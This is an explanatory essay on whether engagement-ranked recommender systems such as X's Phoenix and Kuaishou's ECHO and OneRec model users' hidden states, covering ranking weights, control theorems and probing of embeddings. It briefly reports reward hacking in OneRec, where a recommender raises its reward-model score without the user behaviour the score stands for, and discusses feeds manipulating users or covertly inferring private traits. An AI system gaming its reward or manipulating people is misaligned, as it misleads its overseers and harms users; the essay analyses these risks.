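# Whether engagement-optimising recommenders learn user psychology, and how to constrain them

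## How engagement-ranked feeds work and what learning psychology would mean

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a particular person will see from a stock far too large to look through. Recommenders order the posts on X and Instagram, the short videos on Kuaishou in China and the products on Amazon. Most of the large ones rank by *engagement*, meaning observable behaviour that a platform counts and optimises, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Such a system improves by predicting people's behaviour better. This raises the questions of whether training gives the system a model of its users' moods, traits and susceptibilities, and whether the system can then increase engagement by changing people as well as by serving them.

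The earliest recommenders simply asked. GroupLens, a mid-1990s filter for the Usenet discussion forums, collected ratings by single keystroke, and Netflix later collected stars. Most people would not rate everything they read or watched, according to a text by the non-profit Partnership on AI that Preamble republished, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. Ratings, survey answers and taps on "not interested" are explicit signals, because the user gives them in order to express an opinion. Clicks, pauses and seconds watched are implicit signals, a by-product of using the app. (A like sits awkwardly between the two.)

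Implicit signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. People watch long videos for longer, whether or not they enjoy them more. In *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a paper on Instagram's feed ranking, the raw prediction of viewing time had a correlation of 0.216 with video length. When the engineers trained on viewing times grouped into buckets, the correlation nearly disappeared. Engagement also doesn't track what people value. X users engage more with posts they disagree with, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

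### One request, step by step

When someone opens the app, the platform has millions of recent posts to choose from. Running its best model on all of them would take too much computation, so a less demanding step, called candidate retrieval, first cuts them to a shortlist. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and put the shortlist at about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts they don't.

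The system finds the strangers' posts using *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers, learned in training, that each represent a user or an item. One network turns the user's history into an embedding, another does the same for every post, and the software keeps the posts whose embeddings best match the user's. The usual measure of a match is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. With embeddings of only two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.83 against a post at (0.9, 0.1) and 0.25 against a post at (0.1, 0.8), so the first post makes the shortlist. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and nobody assigns the positions a meaning. Training adjusts the numbers until users match the posts they engage with. One position may end up tracking an interest in football, and another may track something we have no word for.

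The shortlist then goes to a heavier model, the ranker. For each post it estimates the probability that this viewer will like it, reply to it, share it, hide it and so on. A separate formula, the *value model*, combines the predicted actions into one ranking score. In its common form the score is a weighted sum,

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight that the platform has given to that action. The app sorts the posts by S and shows the top of the list.

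This example uses three posts with invented probabilities and weights: 1 for a like, 8 for a reply and −40 for "not interested".

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.30 + 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.42 |
| Angry political claim | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.10 + 0.64 − 0.24 = 0.50 |
| Long science article | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.15 |

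The political claim ranks first, even though this viewer is three times as likely to like the photo and six times as likely to hide the claim. If the weight on replies were halved, the claim would score 0.18, well behind the photo at 0.34. With the original weight, the claim would score 0.10 and rank last for a calmer viewer whose chance of replying to it was 3 per cent rather than 8.

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) describe the probabilities as a forecasting task and the weights as the platform's judgement. If a feed learns anything about psychology, it learns it through the forecasting, and the weights determine which parts of that knowledge affect the ranking. Li and Gao also note that, because the score is a sum, any action can substitute for any other at a fixed rate. A post that nobody is likely to answer thoughtfully can therefore still rise in the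 feed if it is likely to get quick likes and reposts. Changing the weights changes the rate but doesn't prevent the substitution.

### X's ranker

X is the best documented of the big feeds because the company has published its code several times. According to Li and Gao, the ranker in the 2023 version used several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement. Engineers had to devise and build these features, such as how often a user likes an author's posts.

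The 2026 system instead uses a ranker named Phoenix, which X (2026) describes in the notes to its May release as a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) adapted from the company's Grok-1. Its main input is the sequence of the user's past actions, such as likes, replies and shares. It estimates the probability that the user will take each of the fifteen types of action listed in the notes, from liking and replying to muting and reporting. The company writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

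That holds for estimating relevance, but less well for the feed as a whole, because the system still fetches context such as the accounts and topics a user follows, and people still set the value model by hand. Antipov (2026) went through the working weights that X added to the public code on 13 August in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A predicted like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and sharing by copied link 20. "Not interested" counted −43.2 and a report −234.

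Each weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will take a given action, and on average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 per cent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. Readers wrongly concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a comment to the code the next day to explain why it does not.

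The system then adjusts the summed score. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep three quarters of their score, and repeated posts by one author keep progressively less, down to a minimum of a quarter. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, the system picks 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35 of them.

Platforms change their ranking weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted of the 2023 release. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists the changes that followed the August release. By early December, the weight on a like was 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" was −55.72. The "not interested" penalty had grown in absolute terms but fallen relative to the weight on a like, from about 86 times that weight to 79.

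Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in X's 2025 repository where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release supplied much more, including the weights and the code that trains Phoenix, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs. Even complete code would describe only the architecture. The trained parameters hold whatever the network has learned to represent about its users, and finding it takes experiments on the model.

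### Kuaishou's long histories

Kuaishou's engineers have taken the same idea, learning from raw sequences of behaviour, much further. *ECHO* (2026) describes a model for user histories of up to 100,000 records. A selector determines which past records to keep. To rank a candidate video, the model retrieves the records relevant to it and condenses them into an estimate of the user's interest. In a seven-day test on 5 per cent of traffic, total time in the app rose by 0.24 per cent on Kuaishou and 0.37 per cent on its Lite version.

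For someone who spends an hour a day on the main app, that comes to about nine seconds. But ECHO was compared with a production system that already modelled long histories, so the figure covers only what ECHO added. The old records evidently contain something that helps to hold people's attention. A test of usage time cannot show whether that is a stable taste, a personality trait or merely a habit of watching certain series.

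OneRec, another Kuaishou project, replaces the separate stages with a single model that generates recommendations directly, much as a language model generates words. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), the change raised total watch time by 1.68 per cent at roughly a tenth of the running cost. OneRec is also trained differently, which matters more than its architecture for the question of whether feeds change people.

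### Immediate and long-run rewards

The standard way to train a ranker is supervised learning. The platform has logs of what it showed, to whom, and what each person did next. The model outputs a probability for each logged case, and training adjusts the parameters to bring the probabilities closer to what happened. If the model gave a like a 10 per cent chance and the user did like the post, training raises that estimate. The model therefore learns to predict the immediate response to each item. A recommender trained only on these responses is *myopic*, meaning that it in effect picks the item with the highest expected reward r at the present step, without considering what the user does next week.

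A *long-horizon* recommender maximises engagement summed over many future steps. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Its target is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

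In an invented example, video A holds a user for 60 seconds, after which they leave for good. Video B holds them for 40 seconds and brings them back the next day for another 50. A myopic recommender shows A. With γ at 0.9, B is worth 40 + 0.9 × 50 = 85, so a long-horizon recommender shows B. This value is the same whether B is the first lesson of a good language course, a cliffhanger, or the start of a habit the user will regret.

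Whether reinforcement learning makes a recommender optimise for the long term depends on how far ahead its rewards reach. In the first version of OneRec, the reward came from a reward model, a second network that scores the recommendations. An immediate score of this kind can leave out any effect on the following week, just as a click prediction does. The results also depend on what the reward measures. In one experiment in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), reinforcement learning raised watch time by about 6 per cent but reduced the number of videos viewed by nearly 14 per cent. With a different reward, called P-Score, both rose by less than 1 per cent. The team's next paper, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), lists reward hacking among the risks of relying on a reward model alone. In reward hacking, the recommender learns to raise the score without producing the user response that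 the score represents.

According to X's published description, Phoenix is myopic. It predicts immediate actions, one post at a time, and its design prevents the candidates from influencing one another's scores. But engineers also shape any such model more slowly, by testing changes on live users and keeping the ones that do well. When they judge changes by total app time over a week, as in the ECHO test, this selection favours whatever brings people back during that week. A ranker with a short horizon can therefore come from a process with a longer one, though the pressure on it is much cruder than training on long-run reward would be.

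### What "learning psychology" could mean

People who say feeds learn our psychology may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the model captures regularities in behaviour, which is what the field normally means by user modelling. In *HORIZON*, Goel, Chitale and colleagues (2026) formally define the task as finding the most probable next item, given the sequence of items a user has interacted with so far. A model can do this well without any real picture of the person. People who buy a tent tend to buy a sleeping mat, and a table of which items go together fully captures that pattern. Goel and colleagues criticise the usual benchmarks for rewarding this kind of shortcut. On their own benchmark, built from the Amazon reviews of about 54 million users, the standard sequence model BERT4Rec performed markedly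 worse on users who were absent from its training data. A high prediction score therefore shows little more than that the model has found regularities.

A stronger claim is that the model encodes *hidden states*, which are facts about a user, such as a mood, belief, taste or trait, that affect behaviour but that the platform does not directly record. The model would encode loneliness, for example, if an analyst could recover it from the model's internal numbers, even if no part of the embedding were labelled "lonely". The evidence would be more convincing if altering those numbers also changed the model's predictions.

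The boldest claim is that the model captures how a person changes in response to what the feed shows them. Beyond the person's present state, the model would have to represent, at least implicitly, how their state after a recommendation depends on their state before it and on the item shown.

Suppose a man who has just gone through a separation watches videos about heartbreak at two in the morning. A model that has learned the regularities in viewing behaviour will predict that he will watch more of them at that hour, because other people with similar histories did. If it also encodes his low mood, its predictions should shift for unrelated items too, such as comedy or advertisements for alcohol. A model of how he changes would predict how likely he is to be back at two in the morning after a week of heartbreak videos, and how likely after a week of something else.

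Later sections test each claim separately. Even the strongest claim, if true, would not establish *manipulation*, since the language course in the earlier example also needs a model of how its pupils change. Manipulation here means influencing what people believe, want or do, by bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it, towards ends they would not endorse if they understood the process.

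## Why optimising for engagement favours a model of the user

Two arguments suggest that training a recommender for engagement pushes it to model users' moods or traits, even if its engineers never set out to do so. The prediction argument is that hidden states affect what people click, so a system that picks up traces of those states will predict clicks better. This argument is simple and largely sound. The control argument is that anything that reliably steers a system over many steps must contain a model of how that system behaves. A theorem supports this argument, but the theorem fits recommenders rather badly.

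### Hidden states and better predictions

An invented example shows how the gain arises. A user is tired half the time and alert the other half, and the app can show either a short clip or a lecture. The user clicks with these probabilities:

| | Tired | Alert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Lecture | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

A recommender with no information about the user's state can use only the averages, so it always shows the clip and gets 0.50 clicks per showing. A recommender that can always tell the state shows the clip to the tired user and the lecture to the alert one, and gets (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70.

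Real systems have only hints about a user's state, such as the hour or the speed of swiping. Suppose the hints indicate the right state 80 per cent of the time. When they indicate "tired", the clip gets an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 clicks. When they indicate "alert", the lecture gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. The overall average is 0.61, so imperfect hints give just over half of the possible gain.

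A model can learn to detect tiredness without labels, because the clicks, hours and swipes in the logs hint at it. A model that gives the clip a 50 per cent chance every time has an average squared error of 0.25. If it uses the hints to predict 68 per cent sometimes and 32 per cent at other times, the error falls to about 0.22. With perfect knowledge of the state, it would be 0.16. Training favours using the hints because doing so reduces the error.

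A network could adjust its recommendations to a user's tiredness without representing tiredness, by connecting every hint to every post separately. With 20 hints and 1,000 posts whose appeal depends on tiredness, that takes 20,000 connections. Combining the hints into one number, which then raises or lowers each post's score, takes only 1,020. Embeddings are tiny compared with the stock of posts, so the compact solution has an advantage. It also works sooner for a new post, since the network needs to learn only how that post's appeal changes with the one number. An internal stand-in for tiredness is therefore likely, but it may not match what we mean by the word, and could just as well track a mix of tiredness, boredom and sitting on a bus.

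The argument covers only states that leave traces in the data and affect behaviour. If a new baby and a bout of insomnia lead to the same clicks, the system gains nothing by telling them apart. The hints also have to be accurate enough to change what the system recommends. In the example, if they are right less than about 56 per cent of the time, the clip remains the better choice whatever they indicate, so the better predictions they allow bring no extra clicks.

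Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a general version of the argument, using bets. The system has a history to go on, an action and a possible outcome are specified, and the system bets on whether the outcome will follow. Its *regret* is the shortfall from the best achievable success rate, as a fraction of that rate. Now take two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. If the system's memory treats them alike, it must do badly on at least one of them. Nayebi's bound on the average regret is

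regret ≥ q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ),

where γ is how far the odds lie from fifty-fifty and q is the share of cases in which the memory merges two histories that need opposite bets.

In the tired-or-alert example, the bet is whether the user will click the clip. The probability of a click is 0.8 in one state and 0.2 in the other, so γ is 0.3, and a memory that always merges the two states has q = 1. The bound is therefore 0.375, which matches the actual loss exactly. The best achievable success rate is 80 per cent and the merged memory achieves at most 50 per cent, so the loss is 30 percentage points, or 37.5 per cent of the best rate. The result requires only bets about the next response, so it applies to a myopic click predictor as well as to a long-horizon system.

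Nayebi states explicitly that the result forces a system to make only the distinctions that its tasks test. On a real feed, people click most posts less than half the time in any state, so "no click" is always the better bet and this version of the theorem doesn't force the system to make any distinctions. In a variant, the system chooses between betting on the click and entering a lottery with known odds. Its choices across a range of odds reveal the actual probabilities. Ranking one post against hundreds of others is closer to the variant, because small differences in probability change the order.

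### The good regulator

The control argument goes back to cybernetics. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) offers a proof that any regulator which is "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share a structure. Loosely speaking, a feed that keeps someone watching regulates that person's attention, as a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room. If the title were right as it stands, every successful feed would have to be a model of its users.

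The proof shows much less than that. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that it establishes only that a regulator of a certain kind responds to each state in a fixed way, with no randomness. That response could be the same in every state, in which case the regulator would hardly be a model of anything. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complicated.

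Virgo and colleagues then proved a theorem that does cover every good regulator, which they define as one that can keep things within a chosen set of acceptable states indefinitely. To do so, they had to change what counts as a model. Under their definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that update consistently as new inputs arrive. But these beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial. An app that kept its subscribers by showing everyone the same hit series would have a model of them in this sense, so the theorem cannot settle whether feeds learn users' psychology.

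### What success at many goals requires

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove a stronger result. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. They define a world model in terms of these *transition probabilities*. For a recommender, the states would be conditions of the user, the actions would be recommendations, and the transition probabilities would describe how people change in response to what they see. A theorem that applied to feeds would bear directly on the boldest of the three claims about learning psychology.

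The agent in the theorem accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be a single outcome or a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is its depth. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. With δ at 0.1, for instance, it does at least 90 per cent as well. Then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

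|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the bound is a nearly useless 0.75 at depth 2, but it falls to 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. Depth matters more than reliability, since raising δ to 0.5 at depth 50 only raises the bound to 0.14. The bound is less informative for rare transitions. If a transition happens 1 per cent of the time, the bound at depth 50 with δ at 0.1 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a capable agent may have learned almost nothing about it. A harm that affects one user in a hundred could be such a transition.

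In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. For example, a recommender has to show a heartbreak video to a man in a low mood on 20 separate occasions. With its first action, it must commit either to his returning the next night at most r times out of the 20 or to his returning more than r times. A good agent will choose "more than r" when r is 0 and "at most r" when r is 20, and an analyst can estimate the probability of his return from the point where it switches. If it switches at r = 14, the man returns about 70 per cent of the time. The analyst can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to fill in the whole table of transition probabilities without looking inside the agent. The agent's *policy*, the rule that turns situations and goals into actions, must therefore encode the table. The theorem does not show whether the agent uses that information to plan.

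Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on agents that break the theorem's main assumption. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at roughly the rate the theorem would predict. Good average performance seems to be enough to recover a model, at least in an environment that small.

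### Click predictors

The same authors proved nearly the opposite for myopic agents. Even if an agent is optimal at every goal decided by the very next state, its choices don't narrow down any transition probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1. Such an agent only needs to pick the action most likely to work. In the earlier example, it shows the tired user the clip because 0.8 is higher than 0.3, and it would do the same if the figures were 0.31 and 0.3. It would also show the clip whether that left the user sleepier or woke them up.

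Unlike this agent, a click predictor outputs probabilities as well as choices, so anyone with access to the model can read off how likely a user is to like a post. A myopic ranker such as X's Phoenix need not represent the state the user will be in afterwards, because it has no reward that depends on that state.

Phoenix may still capture some information about how users change, because it predicts from the user's past actions, and those actions were responses to earlier recommendations. An analyst could give a model of this type one history with a week of heartbreak videos and another with a week of comedy, then compare its predictions for the following night. Any difference would be a crude forecast of how the person changes. Myopic training can therefore produce something like a model of how users change as a by-product of modelling their histories.

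Such a forecast mixes up the effect of the videos with differences between the people who watch them. People who watch heartbreak videos for a week were probably already in a different condition from people who watch comedy. The model can therefore predict accurately for the people in its logs but be wrong about what would happen if the feed pushed heartbreak videos on someone who would not otherwise have watched them. To separate the two, a platform has to vary what it shows for reasons unrelated to the user, for example by choosing some items at random.

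### One reward and a partly hidden user

The control argument is weak even for long-horizon recommenders. They look like a much better fit for it because their reward depends on what people do after today, but the theorem is about an agent that can pursue any of a large family of goals, and such a recommender has only a single reward.

The invented video B was worth 85 because it brought 40 seconds today and 50 tomorrow, with γ at 0.9. It would also be worth 85 if the user had only an even chance of returning but stayed for 100 seconds, since 40 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 85. A recommender that has learned the figure 85 will choose correctly in both cases, so its choices won't reveal which one it is in. A further goal, such as getting the user back tomorrow for however long, would require it to distinguish the two cases, but maximising engagement doesn't. To maximise engagement, the recommender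 needs the long-run value of each recommendation for each sort of user. That value depends on how people change, but it compresses the changes into one number.

X's ranker predicts many kinds of action, but all of them are immediate responses, so they don't supply the missing variety. The theorem requires multi-step goals, and predicting more kinds of immediate response adds only one-step goals.

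The theorem's environment also differs from a feed's. The theorem assumes that every state is reachable from every other, but a user who deletes the app may never come back. It assumes fixed transition probabilities, but the same person may respond differently at 15 and at 25. Finally, it assumes that the agent observes the full state and chooses without randomness, and three papers from 2026 address these two assumptions.

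Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that always tosses a coin between two goals does at least half as well as the best agent, yet we can learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that goals offering only two alternatives are enough, which makes the required family of goals far smaller, though its size still grows exponentially with depth.

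The extension to partly hidden states requires that the goals refer to the true states, even though the agent cannot observe them, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to observations, as Cifuentes notes, an optimal agent may not need the true transitions at all. A recommender's reward consists of observations, such as clicks and time spent, and doesn't include feelings such as relief or loneliness. The extended theorem therefore doesn't apply to a feed and a user's inner state, except to the extent that the state shows up in what the platform records.

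The case is stronger for hidden states. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that faces the same observed situation under two hidden conditions, each requiring a different action. It proves that, even with a single goal, an agent that performs close enough to the optimum under both conditions must have different memory in each. The tired-or-alert user fits this description, because the app looks the same when it opens but the best recommendation depends on the user's state. The theorem compares actions with each other, so it holds even when every click is improbable. But the smaller the right action's advantage, the closer to optimal the agent must be for the theorem to apply.

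Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end. Under one of two hidden conditions, the up and down controls are swapped without notice. Agents with no memory reached the correct end 19 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, because contradictory training signals left them wavering at the fork. Agents with some form of memory did so 75 to 88 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the hidden condition from the agents' internal numbers. When an agent first reached the fork, before it had tried either control, the probe did no better than chance. Once the agent had tried one arm and come back, the probe was right 97 to 100 per cent of the time for agents with memory, but still at chance for those without.

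The proof for recovering the transition probabilities also requires a set of additional goals that test one-step predictions, and a memory rich enough to estimate the value of each. In the experiment, a second network predicted the next position at the fork from one agent's memory. It was wrong 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common outcome.

A single engagement reward can therefore force a recommender to register the hidden states that change the best recommendation. None of these theorems shows that it must also learn how the feed changes those states. All the theorems also assume near-optimal performance or low average regret, and nobody has shown how close a commercial feed comes to the best performance possible with its data.

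### Correlations without psychology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that people mythologise these systems. His essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes the big platforms' methods as variations on one idea, which is to look at how similar users responded to similar posts. Users count as similar mainly if they engaged with the same posts, and posts count as similar mainly if the same users engaged with them. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but he says their expertise goes into app design, and that very little human insight into what makes a good recommendation goes into the algorithms.

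His best illustration is the advertisement with a picture of earwax or toenail fungus. Hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so the system counts this one as a success if one person in a thousand clicks on it out of morbid curiosity. It doesn't count the people who leave the page in disgust. A system that understood human psychology would presumably have predicted that disgust.

Narayanan also has an explanation for why TikTok seems to know its users better than they know themselves. In *TikTok's Secret Sauce* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2022), he describes the app's algorithm as a standard recommender and notes that only about 5 per cent of views lead to a heart. Swiping past a bad video takes so little effort that people barely notice the misses, whereas on YouTube each one meant going back to a menu. The same ease lets TikTok try unlikely videos, some of which turn out to be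 uncannily right.

One can push this objection further than Narayanan does. By his estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records of more than half a million videos. With that much data from each of a billion people, a platform could in principle do without a model of the user. When someone opens the app at one in the morning after skipping three lectures, the system could look up earlier occasions when people with similar records did the same, and show what they clicked. It would get the gain from the tired-or-alert example without any concept of tiredness. It could also look up which of those people came back the next day. On this view, "psychology" is our interpretation of a very large set of records of what occurred together.

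The low engagement rates are weaker evidence for the objection than they seem, because people can be hard to predict even for a system that identifies their mood correctly. If we divide all the probabilities in the tired-or-alert example by 100, a recommender that always identifies the user's state gets clicks on 0.7 per cent of showings, and one that has no information about it gets 0.5 per cent. An observer who saw only the 0.7 per cent figure might conclude that the system had barely modelled its users, even though it always identified the one state that mattered.

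The lookup table is a more serious challenge, but to achieve the gain it still has to group users who skip lectures at one in the morning and treat them differently from other users, which is the distinction that Nayebi and Yamin's theorems require. Narayanan himself describes algorithms that find hidden attributes without labels. *Matrix factorisation*, a technique from the Netflix Prize competition of the late 2000s, takes a table of who liked what and works out a set of qualities for the films and matching preferences for the viewers. Given enough data, it rediscovers genres without naming them. When Black users complained that Netflix was choosing thumbnails by race, the company answered that it didn't ask for anyone's race. Narayanan thinks both can be true, because an algorithm can reconstruct race, or something close to it, from viewing habits.

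He accepts that recommenders pick up hidden facts about people but doubts that this amounts to understanding them. This leaves a factual question about which hidden states the models encode. The easiest attributes to use for predicting clicks might be hobbies, language and bedtime, and include nothing a psychologist would call a mood or a trait. Settling this requires evidence from probing trained models, not just argument.

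The objection is much stronger against the claim that recommenders learn how people change. A table of past co-occurrences can't separate what a feed did to people from what they were already like, and it has no entry for a sequence of recommendations that nobody has yet received. The objection is least convincing for recommenders that learn by trial and error on live users. These systems vary what they show and record what happens next, so their data contain some of the effects of their own choices. Whether changing people then increases their reward depends on what the reward counts.

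## What trained recommenders represent about people

When researchers look inside trained recommenders, they mostly find tastes, such as a liking for horror films, K-pop or gluten-free baking. They can also infer some facts about users, such as gender and age, though not very accurately. There is much less evidence on moods and personality, partly because the usual methods and datasets are poorly suited to finding them.

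### Probing user embeddings

Researchers can use probes, like the one in the grid-world experiment, to look for personal traits in user embeddings. To test for gender, a researcher takes a trained recommender and collects the embeddings of users who have stated their gender. The simplest probe multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and guesses "woman" if the total passes a threshold. The researcher fits the weights on some of the users and tests the probe on the rest. If it does better than a guess made without the embedding, the embedding contains information about gender, even if the recommender never received gender as an input.

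*Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (Resheff, Elazar and colleagues, 2018) ran this test on MovieLens, a public dataset with a million film ratings from 6,040 people. The probe guessed gender correctly for 77.8 per cent of users. Always guessing "man" would have been right for 71.7 per cent, so the probe made about a fifth fewer errors than that. For age, in seven bands, it was right for 44.9 per cent of users, against 34.7 per cent for always guessing the most common band.

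Later studies also found private attributes in the embeddings of other kinds of recommender, according to *Encoded but Exposed* (2026). But the raw records reveal at least as much. *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) cites 80 per cent accuracy in predicting gender directly from film ratings. It also proposes a recommender that chooses which films to ask about to work out a private trait quickly, before the user notices. A video feed also chooses what people respond to, so it could in principle do the same.

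Resheff and colleagues also offer a proof that useful recommenders must leak relevant traits. Let v be the user's response to an item, v̂ the recommender's prediction and d the trait. Their theorem is

I(v; v̂) > H(v | d) ⟹ I(v̂; d) > 0,

where I is the information that two quantities share and H(v | d) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the trait. If the predictions supply more information than that remaining uncertainty, some of it must overlap with the trait.

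The paper concludes that every meaningful recommender leaks, but its theorem has a very demanding condition. In the earlier tired-or-alert example, knowing the user's state leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about a click on the clip, and a recommender that always identifies the state supplies only 0.28 bits of information about the click. The theorem therefore does not apply even to a recommender that plainly encodes the state, so the case for leakage depends on the probes.

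### Splitting embeddings into features

A probe can find only a trait that someone chose in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that splits embeddings into separate features without a preset list of traits, but people then have to work out what each feature means.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, a study from Amazon, set out the assumption behind the method. They treat a user's embedding u as approximately a weighted sum,

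u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a direction that stands for one pattern of behaviour and each w is how strongly the user shows it. Most of the weights are zero. One shopper might be 0.7 times "dog lover" plus 0.3 times "new parent". The directions can overlap, so an embedding of 64 numbers can hold many more than 64 patterns.

The autoencoder learns both the directions and the weights. Its first layer turns the embedding into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its second layer is trained to rebuild the embedding from the few nonzero ones. To keep most of the numbers at zero, the designers either penalise the use of many features or limit how many can be active at once.

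Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned the directions football (1, 0), cooking (0, 1) and stadium food (0.71, 0.71). It could rebuild a user at (0.71, 0.71) from 0.71 of football plus 0.71 of cooking, or from stadium food alone. It will use stadium food, because that takes one feature instead of two. This is usually a sensible reading, but someone who likes football and cooking but not stadium food would be represented the same way.

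*Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a sparse autoencoder called RecSAE and applies it to four recommenders, each trained on four datasets: Amazon groceries, MovieLens films, Last.fm music and Yelp businesses. RecSAE takes the 64 numbers that represent a user just before the recommender scores the items and expands them into 1,024 features, of which at most 8 can be active at a time.

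To name a feature, the researchers gave a language model five of the cases that activated it most strongly and asked for a description. They then tested the description on ten new cases, five that activated the feature and five that didn't. The language model had to tell the two groups apart using the description alone.

For SASRec, a transformer recommender, trained on groceries, 157 of 1,004 distinct descriptions of the autoencoder's features passed with a score of at least 80 per cent. Descriptions of 10 of the 64 original numbers also passed. Both rates are about 16 per cent, so on this dataset the autoencoder produced many more readable features but not a higher proportion of them. On Yelp the proportion rose too, from 1 in 64 to 173 in 1,017. Three experts checked 100 of the high-scoring descriptions and rated their relevance at 3.89 out of 4 on average.

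The features in Wang and colleagues' examples include gluten-free baking mixes, organic baby food, *Star Trek*, the Beatles, Nordic folk music and coffee shops in New Orleans. The recommenders' data identified users and items only by ID number, so they learned these groupings purely from who chose what.

Other studies found much the same. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) looked for *monosemantic* features, which each stand for a single concept. In one of the film recommenders it studied, the 50 films that most strongly activated the horror feature were all horror films, but only 48 per cent of the top 50 for the animation feature were animated. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between each film genre and the feature that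 best matched it, which ranged from 0.71 for horror to 0.29 for crime.

### Tastes and facts about people

Nearly all the features that researchers have named in these studies concern content. Arviv and colleagues found one exception, a popularity feature that responds to hits of any genre. Kozaczuk and colleagues found others that track how much and how recently a person has watched, regardless of which films. They identified these features by comparing the users who activated a feature most strongly with other users who had watched about as many films. If no genre or era distinguished the two groups, they concluded that the feature tracked the amount of viewing.

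Heavy viewing is a fact about the person and is clearly relevant to a system that maximises viewing, but the platform already records it, so it isn't a hidden state.

The naming procedure favours content because the language model is given titles and product categories. It will describe a feature as "organic baby food" whether the feature stands for a kind of product or for having a baby. A feature that stood for loneliness might look like an odd mixture of films. Kozaczuk and colleagues' filter removed about a third of the film features because the language model's confidence in its descriptions was too low. The researchers expect most of these features to make sense given richer information about the items. They could represent finer distinctions of taste, but we would also expect features for moods or traits to be among them.

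Kozaczuk and colleagues also looked for facts about people directly. One of their datasets combines the Amazon purchases of about 5,000 American consumers with a survey of their life events. The researchers gave a language model the names of the features and a description of an audience, such as new parents. The model picked the relevant features, and the system ranked the shoppers by how strongly they showed those features. The researchers tested two events, having a child and moving home, which were on average 5.3 times as common among the top-ranked shoppers as among shoppers in general.

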